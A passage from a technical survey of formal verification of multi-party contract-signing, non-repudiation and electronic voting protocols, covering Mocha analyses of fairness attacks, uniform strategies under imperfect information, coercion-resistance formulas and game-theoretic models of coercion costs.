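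Promises have levels, which rise as the protocol advances. With three signers, P3 begins by sending level-1 promises to P1 and P2 and waits for level-2 promises from both. If these don't arrive, P3 can ask T to abort. If they do, P3 sends level-3 promises and waits for level-3 promises in return. From this point on, if a message is missing, P3 asks T to recover the contract, which T does by converting promises into signatures. At the end, the signers exchange signatures together with level-4 promises.

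With more than two signers, T may have to overturn an abort. Suppose P2 asks for an abort early on, receives it, and dishonestly continues with the protocol. P3 later sends out its signature and gets nothing back from P2. If T refused to help because of the earlier abort, P3 would have given away its signature without getting P2's in return. But if P2 had honestly stopped after the abort, overturning it could leave P2 without a contract while others held its signature. T has to infer from the promises it sees whether P2 stopped or continued.

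In Garay and MacKenzie's design, T bases this decision on two sets. *S* contains the signers who have received an abort. *F* contains further signers to whom T applies a different test, but Garay and MacKenzie never clearly explained what membership in *F* means.

### Three signers against one

Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov analysed this protocol with the model checker Mocha in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*. They modelled an honest and a dishonest version of each signer. A dishonest signer can send a message as soon as it has the information to build one, even out of order or after it should have stopped. Mocha needs a fixed number of signers, so they wrote a program that generates a separate model for each number.

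The models grow quickly as signers are added. With three signers, the main protocol has 20 messages, and there are 14 different recovery requests. With four, there are 41 messages and 36 recovery requests.

With three signers, the researchers found no violation of fairness. With four, they found eight ways for three dishonest signers to cheat an honest one. They found one by hand, through an error in the designers' proof of correctness, and the other seven with Mocha. In the following attack, P1, P3 and P4 cheat P2.

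| Step | Request to T | Answer | *S* afterwards | *F* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P3 asks to abort | abort | {3} | empty |
| 2 | P1 asks to recover, showing a level-2 promise from P2 and level-1 promises from P3 and P4 | abort | {1, 3} | {2} |
| 3 | P2 asks to recover, showing level-3 promises from P1 and P3 and a level-1 promise from P4 | abort | {1, 2, 3} | {2} |
| 4 | P4 asks to recover, showing level-3 promises from P1, P2 and P3 | signed contract | {1, 2, 3} | {2} |

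P3 and P1 continue with the main protocol after their requests, although the rules forbid it. P1's request in step 2 is bound to fail, but it puts P2 into *F*, because T adds every signer whose promise in the request has a level exactly one below the highest signer number in *S*. The highest-numbered signer in *S* is P3, and P2's promise has level 2, as the protocol requires at that stage.

Before step 3, P2 waits for level-4 promises from P3 and P4. They send nothing, so P2 has to send a request to T. Because P2 is in *F*, T applies the special test, and the request fails. P2 has now left the protocol with an abort, and T will ignore anything more it sends.

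P4 is not in *F*, so T applies the ordinary test, which compares the levels of the promises with the numbers of the signers in *S*. No number in *S* is above 3, and P4's promises all have level 3, so T overturns the abort. P4 receives P2's signature, while P2 has nothing. T should not give P4 the contract, because nothing in the request shows that P2 cheated. An honest P2 also sends P4 a level-3 promise before it has any reason to contact T.

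Two dishonest signers can also cause an unfair outcome without getting a complete contract themselves. P3 plays the same part as in the table and P2 takes P1's part, which puts the honest P1 into *F*. P1 then asks to recover and fails, while the other honest signer, P4, asks to recover and succeeds. P4 ends up with every signature and P1 with none. This cannot happen with only two signers, because there is no second honest signer to benefit. The analysis found no attack by a single dishonest signer.

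### When to overturn an abort

Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol, which the same study examined, has a simpler rule for overturning an abort. In each of *n* + 1 rounds, every signer sends a promise to all the others, and the promises of the last round count as signatures. A signer who asks T for help in round *r* must show everyone's promises from round *r* − 1. T overturns earlier aborts only if all of them date from round *r* − 2 or earlier. Any signer who received such an abort should have stopped, but its promise from round *r* − 1 shows that it continued.

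Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov checked this protocol with two to five signers and found no violations of fairness or timeliness. They did not check abuse-freeness, which the protocol does not aim to provide.

They then used the same principle to repair Garay and MacKenzie's protocol, after smaller changes had failed. The repaired T drops *F* and overturns an abort only if it can infer that every signer in *S* has been dishonest. For each signer in *S*, T records the highest level of promise that an honest signer could have sent before contacting T, with one level for promises to higher-numbered signers and another for promises to lower-numbered ones. A promise above the recorded level shows that the signer who sent it continued the protocol after the abort.

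Under the new rule, the attack in the table fails at step 3. An honest P3 would have sent promises only up to level 1 before asking for an abort, and an honest P1 only up to level 2 before asking for recovery. P2 shows level-3 promises from both, so T concludes that both cheated and gives P2 the contract.

Mocha found no error in the repaired protocol with three or four signers. These checks covered a single run of the protocol, with private channels and without a detailed model of the cryptography. If a dishonest signer can listen in on messages to T, a known attack on GJM also works against the version for several signers. Garay and MacKenzie prevent this by requiring private channels to T.

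### Finding the error behind a failed formula

When a model checker rejects a property such as "nobody ever reaches state *s*", it can print an error trace, a run that leads to *s*. A failed strategic formula generally has no such trace, because a counterexample must include replies to everything the honest signer might try, and these form a branching tree. Mocha therefore reports only that the formula is false, which is little help in finding a flaw among dozens of messages.

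Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov got round this by checking invariant fairness, which considers only states in which the honest signer has stopped. Let *released* mean that some other signer holds Pi's signature, and *obtained* that Pi holds everyone else's. The invariant is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (*stop* → (*released* → *obtained*))

Mocha can print a run that violates it, and checking an invariant is also faster.

Because the invariant does not cover endless waiting, even naive contract signing satisfies it if Alice may stop only after receiving Bob's signature. The researchers closed this gap by first checking timeliness, in the form

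⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨Pi⟩⟩F *stop*

Suppose both formulas are true, and some signer has just received Pi's signature. By timeliness, Pi has a strategy that is sure to reach a state where Pi has stopped. That signer still holds Pi's signature in this state, because nobody loses a signature. By the invariant, Pi therefore holds everyone else's signatures. So Pi's strategy for stopping is also a strategy for obtaining the contract, and the protocol satisfies strategic fairness.

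Conversely, if the invariant fails, Pi has stopped without a contract and can receive nothing more, so strategic fairness fails too. The two properties are therefore equivalent for a timely protocol. Both protocols in the study passed the timeliness check, so checking the invariant was enough. Strong fairness, which requires every honest course of action to succeed, needs a stronger form of timeliness. The models lack this form because they allow honest signers to do nothing indefinitely.

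### Five signers

Mukhamedov and Ryan found that the repaired Garay-MacKenzie protocol is unfair with five signers. In what they call an abort-chaining attack, dishonest signers send T requests in an order that makes it refuse an honest signer who has already released a signature. They argued informally that no change to T's recovery rules could fix this, and in 2008 they published a protocol with a different main part.

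Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols*, checked the new design with Mocha for up to five signers and found no violation of fairness or timeliness. With five signers, the fairness check was too large for a single model, so they split it into 16 cases. In each, one of the four signers who can abort does so first, and one of the other four is the honest victim. They argued that these cases cover every possible attack because a smaller dishonest coalition can do no more than a larger one, but left a formal proof for later. Timeliness checks usually took minutes, while fairness checks could take days.

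The same team examined a family of protocols by Mauw, Radomirović and Torabi Dashti that needs far fewer messages. Four signers need 17, compared with 36 in Mukhamedov and Ryan's protocol. Signers save messages by forwarding one another's promises, and T relies on these forwarded promises to recognise cheating.

Mocha revealed an attack on P2 in the published version for three signers. P3 had continued after an abort, but P1's last message did not include the promise that would have shown this, so T refused to overturn the abort. Zhang and colleagues fixed the fault by requiring P1 to forward that promise. A follow-up, *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols with Minimal Messages*, reports a general attack on abuse-freeness in this family of protocols.

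### A proof inside an abort message

Garay and MacKenzie's original protocol is fair with three signers, but Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov found that it is not abuse-free. The fault comes from T's abort message, which contains a signed copy of *S*.

Suppose P1 and P2 are working together against P3. P3 starts by sending them level-1 promises. P2 sends P1 a promise and asks T to abort, and T agrees. P1 then asks T to recover the contract. T refuses and sends back an abort message with *S* = {1, 2}.

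P1 can use this message to convince Charlie that P3 is taking part. The protocol does not let P1 ask for an abort, so the message must be T's answer to a recovery request. A recovery request must contain a promise from every other signer, and T checks these promises. Charlie can therefore infer that T has checked P3's promise, which he could not have checked himself. P1 and P2 can still either abandon the exchange or complete it.

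Leaving *S* out of the abort message removes the fault. Garay and MacKenzie suggested another solution, letting P1 ask for an abort, so that the message no longer implies that T has seen a promise from P3.

To detect the fault in Mocha, the researchers used the formula

¬⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F (*proof* ∧ ⟨⟨P1, P2⟩⟩G ¬*obtained* ∧ ⟨⟨P1, P2⟩⟩G (*stop* → *signed*))

Here *proof* means that P1 has the revealing abort message, and *obtained* means that P3 has a complete contract. *Stop* means that P3 has stopped, and *signed* means that P1 and P2 both have P3's signature. The formula rules out a state in which P1 and P2 have the proof and both a strategy for failure and a strategy for success.

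Mocha at first found the formula true, because an honest P3 may contact T at any time the protocol permits, and by doing so early it can keep P1 and P2 from getting its signature. The attack works only if P3 waits, so the researchers modelled an optimistic signer, who prefers to give the others some time before contacting T. They gave control of P3's timers to a new player in the coalition with P1 and P2. With a limit of three steps on each wait, the formula became false.

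### What an optimistic signer gives up

Waiting is a disadvantage in other protocols too. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that in every two-party protocol that is fair, timely and optimistic, an optimistic signer at some point gives the other signer an advantage, so no such protocol can be balanced for a signer who waits. Their model of an optimistic signer also lets the opponent control the timers.

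The proof considers a run in which Alice and Bob complete the exchange without the third party. At the start, Bob has no chance of getting Alice's signature unless she takes part, and at the end he has it. So one of Alice's moves must be the first to give him some chance of getting it even if she does nothing more.

Just before this move, Bob cannot get her signature without her help. Because the protocol is timely, he must still be able to end the exchange while she is silent. He cannot end it with her signature, so he must be able to end it in a way that keeps her from getting his. He therefore has a strategy to abort.

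Bob still has this strategy after Alice's move. She sends her message to him, not to the third party, and he can ignore it. Since she is optimistic, she then waits for his reply and does not contact the third party herself. Bob therefore has a strategy to abort the contract and another to complete it by continuing the normal run.

The result does not depend on which signer goes first. In GJM, for example, the signer who starts the protocol has the advantage, although the responder is the first to receive something that could lead to the other's signature. Alice can protect herself by contacting the third party sooner, but then she loses the main benefit of an optimistic protocol. If she waits, the protocol can at best be abuse-free, which means that Bob keeps his advantage but cannot prove he has it.

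Kähler derived the impossibility differently, by showing that no concurrent game structure satisfies a certain set of axioms. To write the axioms, Kähler extended ATL with move selectors, which restrict a player to honest, dishonest or optimistic behaviour.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues point out that their theorem may not apply to protocols that depend on random choices. Aizatulin, Schnoor and Wilke propose such a protocol in *Computationally Sound Analysis of a Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol* and prove that it satisfies a probabilistic form of balance, even if an adversary can delay messages on secure channels.

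### What Charlie can know

Defining abuse-freeness without labelling states by hand requires specifying what Charlie can conclude from the evidence. *Deciding Epistemic and Strategic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols* (Schnoor, 2010) does this in QAPI, a logic that adds probabilities, strategy variables and a knowledge operator to ATL*. The formula K_Charlie φ is true in a state if φ holds in every state that Charlie cannot distinguish from it. For instance, two encrypted messages can look the same to him if he lacks the key.

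If Charlie can follow how many steps the protocol has taken, a protocol is open to abuse when the players can reach a state that satisfies

K_Charlie (the previous state was unbalanced)

The formula refers to the previous state because all players move at once, so Charlie cannot know what the others are doing when Bob hands him the evidence.

Kähler, Küsters and Wilke assume that Charlie knows less. He receives one message from Bob, with no information about its timing, and applies a fixed test to it. The test is convincing if, whenever Bob can pass it, the run is or was in an unbalanced state in which he could pass it. A protocol is open to abuse if Bob can pass a convincing test in some run.

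Standard ATL* cannot express this definition. Charlie's test has to stay the same while the other players change their strategies, but each new ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ that leaves Charlie out would allow him to change it. In QAPI, the test is a named strategy that a formula can assign to Charlie as often as necessary.

Schnoor also has to prevent Charlie from basing his decision on when the message arrives. The model therefore includes a verifier, to whom Charlie forwards the message. The formula requires the verifier to know whether Charlie will accept before Charlie decides, which is possible only if his decision depends on the message alone.

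Schnoor proves that an algorithm can decide every QAPI formula of this kind for protocols in which honest participants take a limited number of steps. Dishonest participants may send messages of any size, but honest ones examine a message only to a fixed depth, so the algorithm can replace the infinite game with a finite one. Abuse-freeness is therefore decidable for these protocols, a question Kähler, Küsters and Wilke had left open. But the size of the finite game is not polynomial in the size of the protocol, so the proof does not guarantee a fast check.

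## Participants who cannot see everything: exchange and voting

Analyses of exchange protocols in Mocha assume that every player sees the whole state of the game. In practice, Alice sees only the messages that reach her and does not know what Bob has told the third party. Melissen remarks that players who knew each other's states would not need to communicate. The assumption can make an unfair protocol look fair, because Alice's strategy may require her to act differently in two situations that she cannot tell apart.

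### A receipt that depends on a guess

Jamroga, Mauw and Melissen (2012) demonstrated the problem in *Fairness in Non-repudiation Protocols*, using a protocol in which every message goes through a trusted third party.

1. Alice sends the third party her message and the evidence of origin (NRO).
2. The third party forwards the message to Bob.
3. Bob sends the third party the evidence of receipt (NRR) and a bit of his choice, 0 or 1.
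4. The third party gives Bob the NRO.
5. Alice sends the third party a bit.
6. If the two bits are equal, the third party gives Alice the NRR. Otherwise she gets nothing.

Alice never learns Bob's bit, so she has to guess. If she guesses wrong, Bob has his evidence and she will never have hers. The protocol is clearly unfair, yet Kremer and Raskin's formula for fairness is true of it. With the channels left out, the formula is

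¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F (NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR)

The bracket describes an unfair state, and one can evaluate it at each stage of the protocol.

- Up to step 3, NRO is false, so no state is unfair.
- After step 4, NRO is true and the game is in one of two states, q0 if Bob sent 0 and q1 if he sent 1. In q0, Alice can get her receipt by sending 0, so ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR is true. In q1, it is true because she can send 1. Neither state is unfair.
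- After step 5, the state is unfair if Alice sent the wrong bit. Bob cannot force this, because she might send the right one.

So Bob has no strategy that guarantees reaching an unfair state, and the formula is true. The flaw is in the second stage. "Send 0 in q0 and 1 in q1" is formally a strategy, but Alice cannot follow it because she cannot tell q0 from q1.

In a less artificial example of Melissen's, the third party's behaviour depends on whether Alice's request or Bob's reply arrives first. If her request arrives first, she gets her receipt only by sending a second request, and if his reply arrives first, she gets it only by not sending one. She cannot see which arrived first, and because she does not know how long the third party will take to answer, she cannot find out by waiting. The formula is again true, because a player who saw the order would know what to do.

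### Strategies that Alice can follow

To repair the analysis, we add to the game structure an indistinguishability relation for each player, which links the states that look the same to that player. A uniform strategy assigns the same move to linked states or, if the player has memory, to histories that look the same to the player at every step.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ then means that the members of C have a joint strategy, made up of uniform strategies, that succeeds from every state that at least one member of C cannot distinguish from the actual one.

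The second condition is also necessary. "Always send 0" and "Always send 1" are both uniform strategies, and they succeed from q0 and q1 respectively. If success from the actual state were enough, ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR would still be true in both states, although Alice would not know which strategy to use. Logicians call this weaker reading objective, and the reading with both conditions subjective.

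Under the subjective reading, ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR is false in q0 and in q1, so both states are unfair. If the rules require an honest Alice to take part, Bob can bring about one of these states just by following the protocol. Kremer and Raskin's formula is now false, as it should be.

### What nobody can force and nobody can prevent

Reading the old formula in the new way is not always enough. Suppose the third party waits for both bits before handing out anything. If the bits are equal, Alice and Bob receive their evidence at the same moment, but if they differ, only Bob receives his.

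Bob now has no evidence while Alice is guessing, so the only unfair states come after a wrong guess. Bob cannot force a wrong guess, because Alice might guess whichever bit he picks. Kremer and Raskin's formula is therefore true even with uniform strategies. But Alice cannot prevent a wrong guess either, and she is no safer than before.

This gap cannot arise in a turn-based game with perfect information. A state is safe here if Bob cannot force an unfair state from it. When Bob moves from a safe state, all his moves lead to safe states, since otherwise he could already force an unfair one. When Alice moves from a safe state, at least one of her moves leads to another safe state, so she can avoid every unfair state by always choosing such a move. To do this, she must know which state she is in. When Bob hides his bit, the two might as well choose at the same moment, as in the game from Alur,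 Henzinger and Kupferman in which neither player can force or prevent a match.

Melissen's corrected formula therefore states directly what Alice needs:

⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩G ¬(NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR)

The new formula requires Alice to have a strategy that avoids every unfair state, and both strategic operators require uniform strategies. It is false for both versions of the guessing protocol if Alice has to take part. The new formula implies the old one, and the two are equivalent in turn-based games with perfect information. Melissen illustrates the difference with the original protocol, but under the subjective reading the old formula is also false there. The two formulas differ in the version with delayed evidence, where the old one is true.

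The correction casts doubt on some earlier results without refuting them. Kremer and Raskin found that the Kremer-Markowitch protocol satisfies their formula, but Alice's strategy might depend on information she lacks. The multi-party results have a similar weakness. Invariant fairness does not involve strategies, so the choice of reading does not affect it, but inferring strategic fairness from it requires timeliness, which means that a signer has a strategy for stopping. Zhang and colleagues checked timeliness only under perfect information, so Melissen warns that the protocols they verified may be fair only under that assumption.

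### One strategy for two jobs

Under the corrected formula, naive contract signing still counts as both fair and effective if Alice can either send her evidence first or stop at once, even though no single strategy of hers provides both.

Melissen's formula for effective fairness combines the two requirements. Let *safe* stand for the corrected fairness formula, and let *honestBob* be true as long as Bob has sent only messages the protocol allows.

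⟨⟨honest Alice, Bob⟩⟩ (*safe* U (NRO ∧ NRR ∧ *honestBob*))

Alice and Bob must be able to complete the exchange by a route on which Alice is safe at every step. *HonestBob* is necessary because Bob must behave honestly on that route but may do anything inside *safe*. Putting "honest Bob" in the coalition would not allow both, because a model has to treat him as either honest or dishonest throughout.

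Melissen proves that effective fairness implies both effectiveness and the corrected fairness formula, with or without perfect information. Effectiveness follows because the route ends with both sides holding their evidence. For fairness, suppose first that the exchange is already complete at the start. Alice then has her receipt and cannot lose it, so no later state is unfair. If the exchange is not complete at the start, "until" means that *safe* must be true in the first state, which is what fairness requires.

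A protocol can be fair and effective without satisfying effective fairness. The send-or-stop protocol is an example. Every route to the exchange passes through a state in which Bob has Alice's evidence and can quit, and *Safe* is false in that state. Under perfect information, an effective protocol that satisfies strategic fairness also satisfies effective fairness, because strategic fairness rules out unfair states on every route.

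The formula still doesn't express that a single strategy achieves both goals, but in a turn-based game with perfect information, Alice can construct one. She follows the agreed route as long as Bob does. If he leaves it, she sees this before her next move and switches to the strategy that *safe* guarantees her.

She cannot do this if she and Bob move at the same time. Melissen proves this with two one-step games, whose outcomes depend on the players' moves as follows.

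| Alice's move | Bob cooperates | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | exchange completed | only Bob has evidence |
| Refuse | nothing exchanged | nothing exchanged |
| Conditional offer | exchange completed | nothing exchanged |

In the first game, Alice can only trust, which is effective but unsafe, or refuse, which is safe but ineffective. The second game adds the conditional offer, which is both effective and safe.

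The same ATL* formulas are true in both games. With the conditional offer, Alice can ensure that the outcome is either a completed exchange or no exchange. By refusing, she can ensure that there is no exchange. Refusing therefore achieves every goal that the offer is sure to achieve, so the extra move doesn't let her force any new goals. Bob alone can force the same goals in both games, and so can Alice and Bob together.

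ATL* therefore cannot express, for games with simultaneous moves, that a single strategy for Alice is both fair and effective. The same holds for turn-based games with imperfect information, because Bob can move first and hide his choice, which produces the same table. Strategy Logic can express this. Melissen still recommends checking the effective-fairness formula with uniform strategies, because this check catches more flaws than the alternatives. A protocol that passes may still force Alice to choose between safety and success without knowing whether Bob is honest.

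### The cost of realism

Under perfect information, the algorithm for ATL builds a strategy one state at a time, because Alice's move in one state doesn't restrict her move in another. But if her strategy must be uniform, she has to make the same move in q0 and q1, which she cannot tell apart, so an algorithm has to consider whole strategies.

If players have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide every case. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, by Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, starts from this known result. The problem is decidable if strategies are memoryless, because a finite graph has only finitely many such strategies. A modeller can loosen this restriction by writing what a player remembers into the states, although this makes the model larger.

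The complexity of model checking also depends on how one measures the size of the input. Model checkers such as MCMAS take a compact description of the system in variables and rules, which can be exponentially shorter than a list of its states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) settled the complexity for such descriptions.

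| Problem | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, uniform memoryless strategies | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL*, uniform memoryless strategies | PSPACE | P^NEXP-complete |

A problem is in Δ₂ᵖ if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with an oracle that answers questions in NP. For ATL, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether a uniform strategy exists for some part of the formula. P^NEXP is the corresponding class with an oracle for NEXPTIME. With compact descriptions, the richer goals of ATL* no longer put the problem in a harder class than ATL does, because searching for a uniform strategy in an exponentially large graph is already that hard.

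These results correct a claim by Huang, Chen and Su that the compact problems for ATL and ATL* are NEXPTIME-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. To show hardness, the proof used a formula about the next step only. Under the objective reading, such a formula depends on a single choice of moves in the current state, and checking it is only PSPACE-complete. To show membership in NEXPTIME, the proof used an exponential-time computation that alternates between "for some choice" and "for every choice". NEXPTIME allows only "for some choice", so the conclusion does not follow.

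Checking next-step formulas is harder under the subjective reading, where it is already P^NEXP-complete. One joint strategy has to work from every state that any coalition member considers possible, and a compact description can represent exponentially many such states.

Another way to make the problem decidable, while letting players keep their full memory, is to restrict how information spreads. Belardinelli and colleagues require that whenever an outsider tells one member of a group *A* something, all members see it. Model checking is then decidable for ATL* formulas whose coalitions contain only members of *A*. If Alice is the only member, the condition holds automatically. Alice is the only coalition in the corrected fairness formula, so checking it remains decidable even with perfect recall. Effective fairness also gives Alice and Bob a joint strategy, so the condition would have to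 hold for the two of them as a group. Other restrictions with the same effect include public broadcasts and hierarchies in which each player sees everything the players below see.

Belardinelli and colleagues apply their result to a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, in which one device checks that another is physically close. In a "terrorist fraud", a dishonest insider helps an attacker pass the check once but does not enable the attacker to pass it alone later. The formula for this attack needs one strategic operator inside another, because the coalition must pass the check now and leave the attacker without a winning strategy in a later run.

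### Votes that nobody can buy

Alice's limited view handicaps her in an exchange, but a voter is protected if a coercer cannot find out how she voted, because he then has no basis for rewarding or punishing her. Electronic voting makes this protection harder to guarantee, because systems that let voters check that their votes were counted may also give them evidence to show a coercer.

A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. It is coercion-resistant if she can vote as she likes while appearing to obey. In *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability*, Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan collected informal definitions of both properties and translated them into ATL* with uniform memoryless strategies. Their formulas use the knowledge operator K and a similar operator B for belief. The four formulas below apply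 to every voter and to all ballot choices *i* and *j*, with *i* and *j* different in the last one.

| Informal definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| She cannot prove her vote to the coercer | ¬⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (voted(*i*) ∧ K_coercer voted(*i*)) |
| She cannot do so even if he cooperates | ¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩F (voted(*i*) ∧ K_coercer voted(*i*)) |
| She can make him believe she voted differently | ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (voted(*i*) ∧ B_coercer voted(*j*)) |
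| She can disobey without his ever finding out | ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (voted(*i*) ∧ G ¬K_coercer ¬voted(*j*)) |

The third formula uses belief because nobody can know something false. The first two concern a true statement about her vote, so they use knowledge. A separate symbol for knowledge is not strictly necessary, because under the subjective reading ⟨⟨coercer⟩⟩(φ U φ) already means that φ is true in every state the coercer considers possible.

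The last formula expresses a definition by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt. Suppose the coercer demands a vote for *j* and the voter prefers *i*.

- K_coercer ¬voted(*j*) means that the coercer knows she did not vote for *j*. He has caught her disobeying.
- ¬K_coercer ¬voted(*j*) means that, as far as he can tell, she may have voted for *j*.
- G in front of this extends it to the whole future, including the publication of the results.
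- voted(*i*) ∧ G ¬K_coercer ¬voted(*j*) describes a moment at which she has voted for her own candidate and he will never be able to rule out that she obeyed.
- ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F means that she has a strategy which is sure to reach such a moment, whatever the coercer and everyone else do.

The words "whatever everyone else does" make this a very strict requirement. If nobody else votes for *j* and the authorities publish exact totals, the coercer sees that *j* received no votes and concludes that the voter disobeyed. An ordinary election with published totals therefore violates the formula, however good its cryptography. In their own formal definition, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt avoid a yes-or-no verdict by measuring how well a coercer can distinguish obedience from a voter's counter-strategy.

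The two formulas for receipt-freeness err in the other direction, because they rule out only strategies that are certain to give the coercer proof. If the voting machine sometimes fails to print a receipt, and neither the voter nor the coercer can prevent this, the formulas can be true even though most voters could sell their votes.

Coercers can also make demands that do not name a candidate. In a forced-abstention attack, the coercer wants the voter to stay away or spoil her ballot. In a randomization attack, he wants her to vote at random. He cannot check whether she made a random choice, so he has to demand something visible that has the same effect. Tabatabaei and colleagues take the example of Prêt à Voter, a system in which each ballot lists the candidates in a random order. The coercer tells the voter to mark the top slot, whoever's name is there. Their formula for resistance to this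 attack is

¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩F K_coercer *markedTop*

This formula is false if the coercer can see which slot the voter marked. But she can still escape the coercion, because Prêt à Voter allows her to give up a ballot for auditing and take a new one until her own candidate is at the top. The formula does not account for this option, because it covers only whether the coercer can learn which slot she marked.

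Tabatabaei and colleagues call these translations preliminary, and checking them on a real system requires large models. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) uses bisimulations to address this problem for ThreeBallot, a protocol in which each voter fills in three ballots. A bisimulation is a relation between two models which guarantees that the same strategic formulas are true in both, so a small model can be checked in place of a large one.

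### Strategies that people can follow

A voter may have a uniform strategy but find it too complicated to use. Natural strategies address this problem. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The player applies the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule's condition is always true. The complexity of a memoryless strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions.

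The voter's way out in Prêt à Voter takes four rules.

1. If you have voted, do nothing.
2. If you have no ballot, ask for one.
3. If your candidate is in the top slot, mark it and cast the ballot.
4. Otherwise, hand the ballot in for auditing.

With one proposition for each fact, the conditions are *voted*, ¬*ballot*, *top* and *true*, so the complexity is five. The rules are easy to remember but tedious to carry out, because with ten candidates in random order the voter needs ten ballots on average. A coercer watching the polling station might notice this.

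*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) measures security by this kind of effort, which a plain ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩ formula does not count. The simpler and less demanding the strategy a voter needs to secure a property, the more secure the system is in that respect. The study applies this measure to vVote, an implementation of Prêt à Voter, and describes the steps that human voters would have to follow. The model checker UPPAAL can then confirm that the proposed strategies achieve their goals.

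The number of symbols in the rules does not reflect the number of ballots. Aruta and colleagues add a cost for each action and a budget that the player cannot refill, so a formula can require a strategy that is both short and within budget. They prove that model checking takes polynomial time if the limits on complexity and budget are fixed. Even so, no budget guarantees the voter's success, because her candidate might never appear at the top, and in a logic that considers only the worst case, that unlucky run counts as much as any other.

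### What coercion costs

All the formulas for coercion resistance are about what a coercer can do. In *Games and Strategies in Analysis of Security Properties*, Tabatabaei (2016) asks whether coercion is worth the expense, using a game between an honest election authority and a coercer. The authority chooses a privacy method, and better methods cost more. The coercer chooses how many voters to bribe or threaten. He pays for each voter and also for finding out how each one voted, which costs more under a better method. Both players know how many votes he needs to change the result.

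In the first version, the authority chooses between no privacy and perfect privacy, under which coercion always fails. Suppose the authority loses 100 if the result is coerced and pays 10 for perfect privacy, while the coercer gains 50 from winning and pays 5 for the necessary bribes. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. If the authority pays for privacy, the coercer does not attack, but then the authority would rather save the money. If it saves the money, the coercer attacks, and then the authority would rather pay.

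The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players choose at random. The authority leaves the election unprotected with probability 5/50, which makes the coercer indifferent between attacking and staying away. The coercer attacks with probability 10/100, which makes the authority indifferent between its two options. The authority's expected loss is 10, the same as if it always protected the election. Announcing its choice in advance helps the authority only if failed attempts at coercion also do harm, because a public commitment to perfect privacy then prevents those attempts.

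The second version is more realistic, because no method can stop a coercer who is willing to pay enough. In the following example, the last two columns show the payoffs of the authority and the coercer, in that order.

| Privacy method | Cost to authority | Cost of coercion | Coercer stays away | Coercer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0, 0 | −100, 45 |
| Weak | 5 | 30 | −5, 0 | −105, 20 |
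| Strong | 10 | 60 | −10, 0 | −110, −10 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the authority provides no privacy and the coercer attacks, which is the worst result for voters. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because an attack already under way succeeds however much the authority spends.

The authority can do better by publicly committing to the strong method before the coercer acts. If the coercer believes the commitment, he stays away, because he would lose 10 by attacking. The authority then loses 10 instead of 100. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Choosing the strong method in secret would not deter a coercer who expected no privacy. Tabatabaei concludes that the authority should announce its security policy and commit to it.

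He also considers players who do not know exactly how many votes would change the result but share an estimate, for instance from published polls. In this version too, the election has no privacy at the Nash equilibrium. The model is simple in other respects, since it has a single coercer, does not include voters as players, and uses one number to represent how hard each method is to break.

Judged by the ATL* formulas, all three methods in the table fail, because under each the coercer has a strategy for finding out how people voted. The strong method still protects the election, because using that strategy costs the coercer more than winning is worth to him.

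## Contract signing when the parties have preferences

Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, in *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols*, judge a protocol by what its participants want as well as what they can do. They count a protocol as correct if it reaches its goal in every rational run, and leave it to the analyst to say which runs are rational. Contract signing is their running example.

### Why all runs are too many and one run too few

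A signer in the ASW protocol may be left without a contract and not ask the third party for a replacement, even though she could get one. The run then ends unfairly, so the protocol fails a test that requires every run to be fair. Melissen objects that nobody deprived this signer of anything. She gave up her contract, presumably because she had other aims, and distinguishing this case from one in which she was cheated requires a model of her aims.

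The usual test for effectiveness has the opposite fault of being too weak, since it requires only that some run completes the exchange. In another of Melissen's examples, Alice and Bob each send a signature and a bit to the third party, which forwards the signatures only if the bits match. Some runs succeed, so the protocol passes the test, but if Alice and Bob have no way to agree on a bit and choose at random, the exchange fails half the time. The same difficulty arises in practice when the third party has little memory. It can keep only a limited number of contracts open, so the signers have to contact it at about the same time.

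### Two payoff tables

Suppose both signers rank the outcomes selfishly. Each assigns 3 to getting the other's signature without giving one, 2 to a completed exchange, 1 to no exchange, and 0 to giving a signature without getting one. Each signer can sign, which means following the protocol, or stop before sending anything. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Naive protocol | Bob stops | Bob signs |
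|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice signs | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Writing Alice's choice first, one can check the four profiles for Nash equilibrium.

- (Sign, Sign) is not an equilibrium, because Bob gets 3 instead of 2 by stopping.
- (Sign, Stop) is not one either, because Alice gets 1 instead of 0 by stopping.
- In (Stop, Sign), Alice gets 2 instead of 1 by signing.
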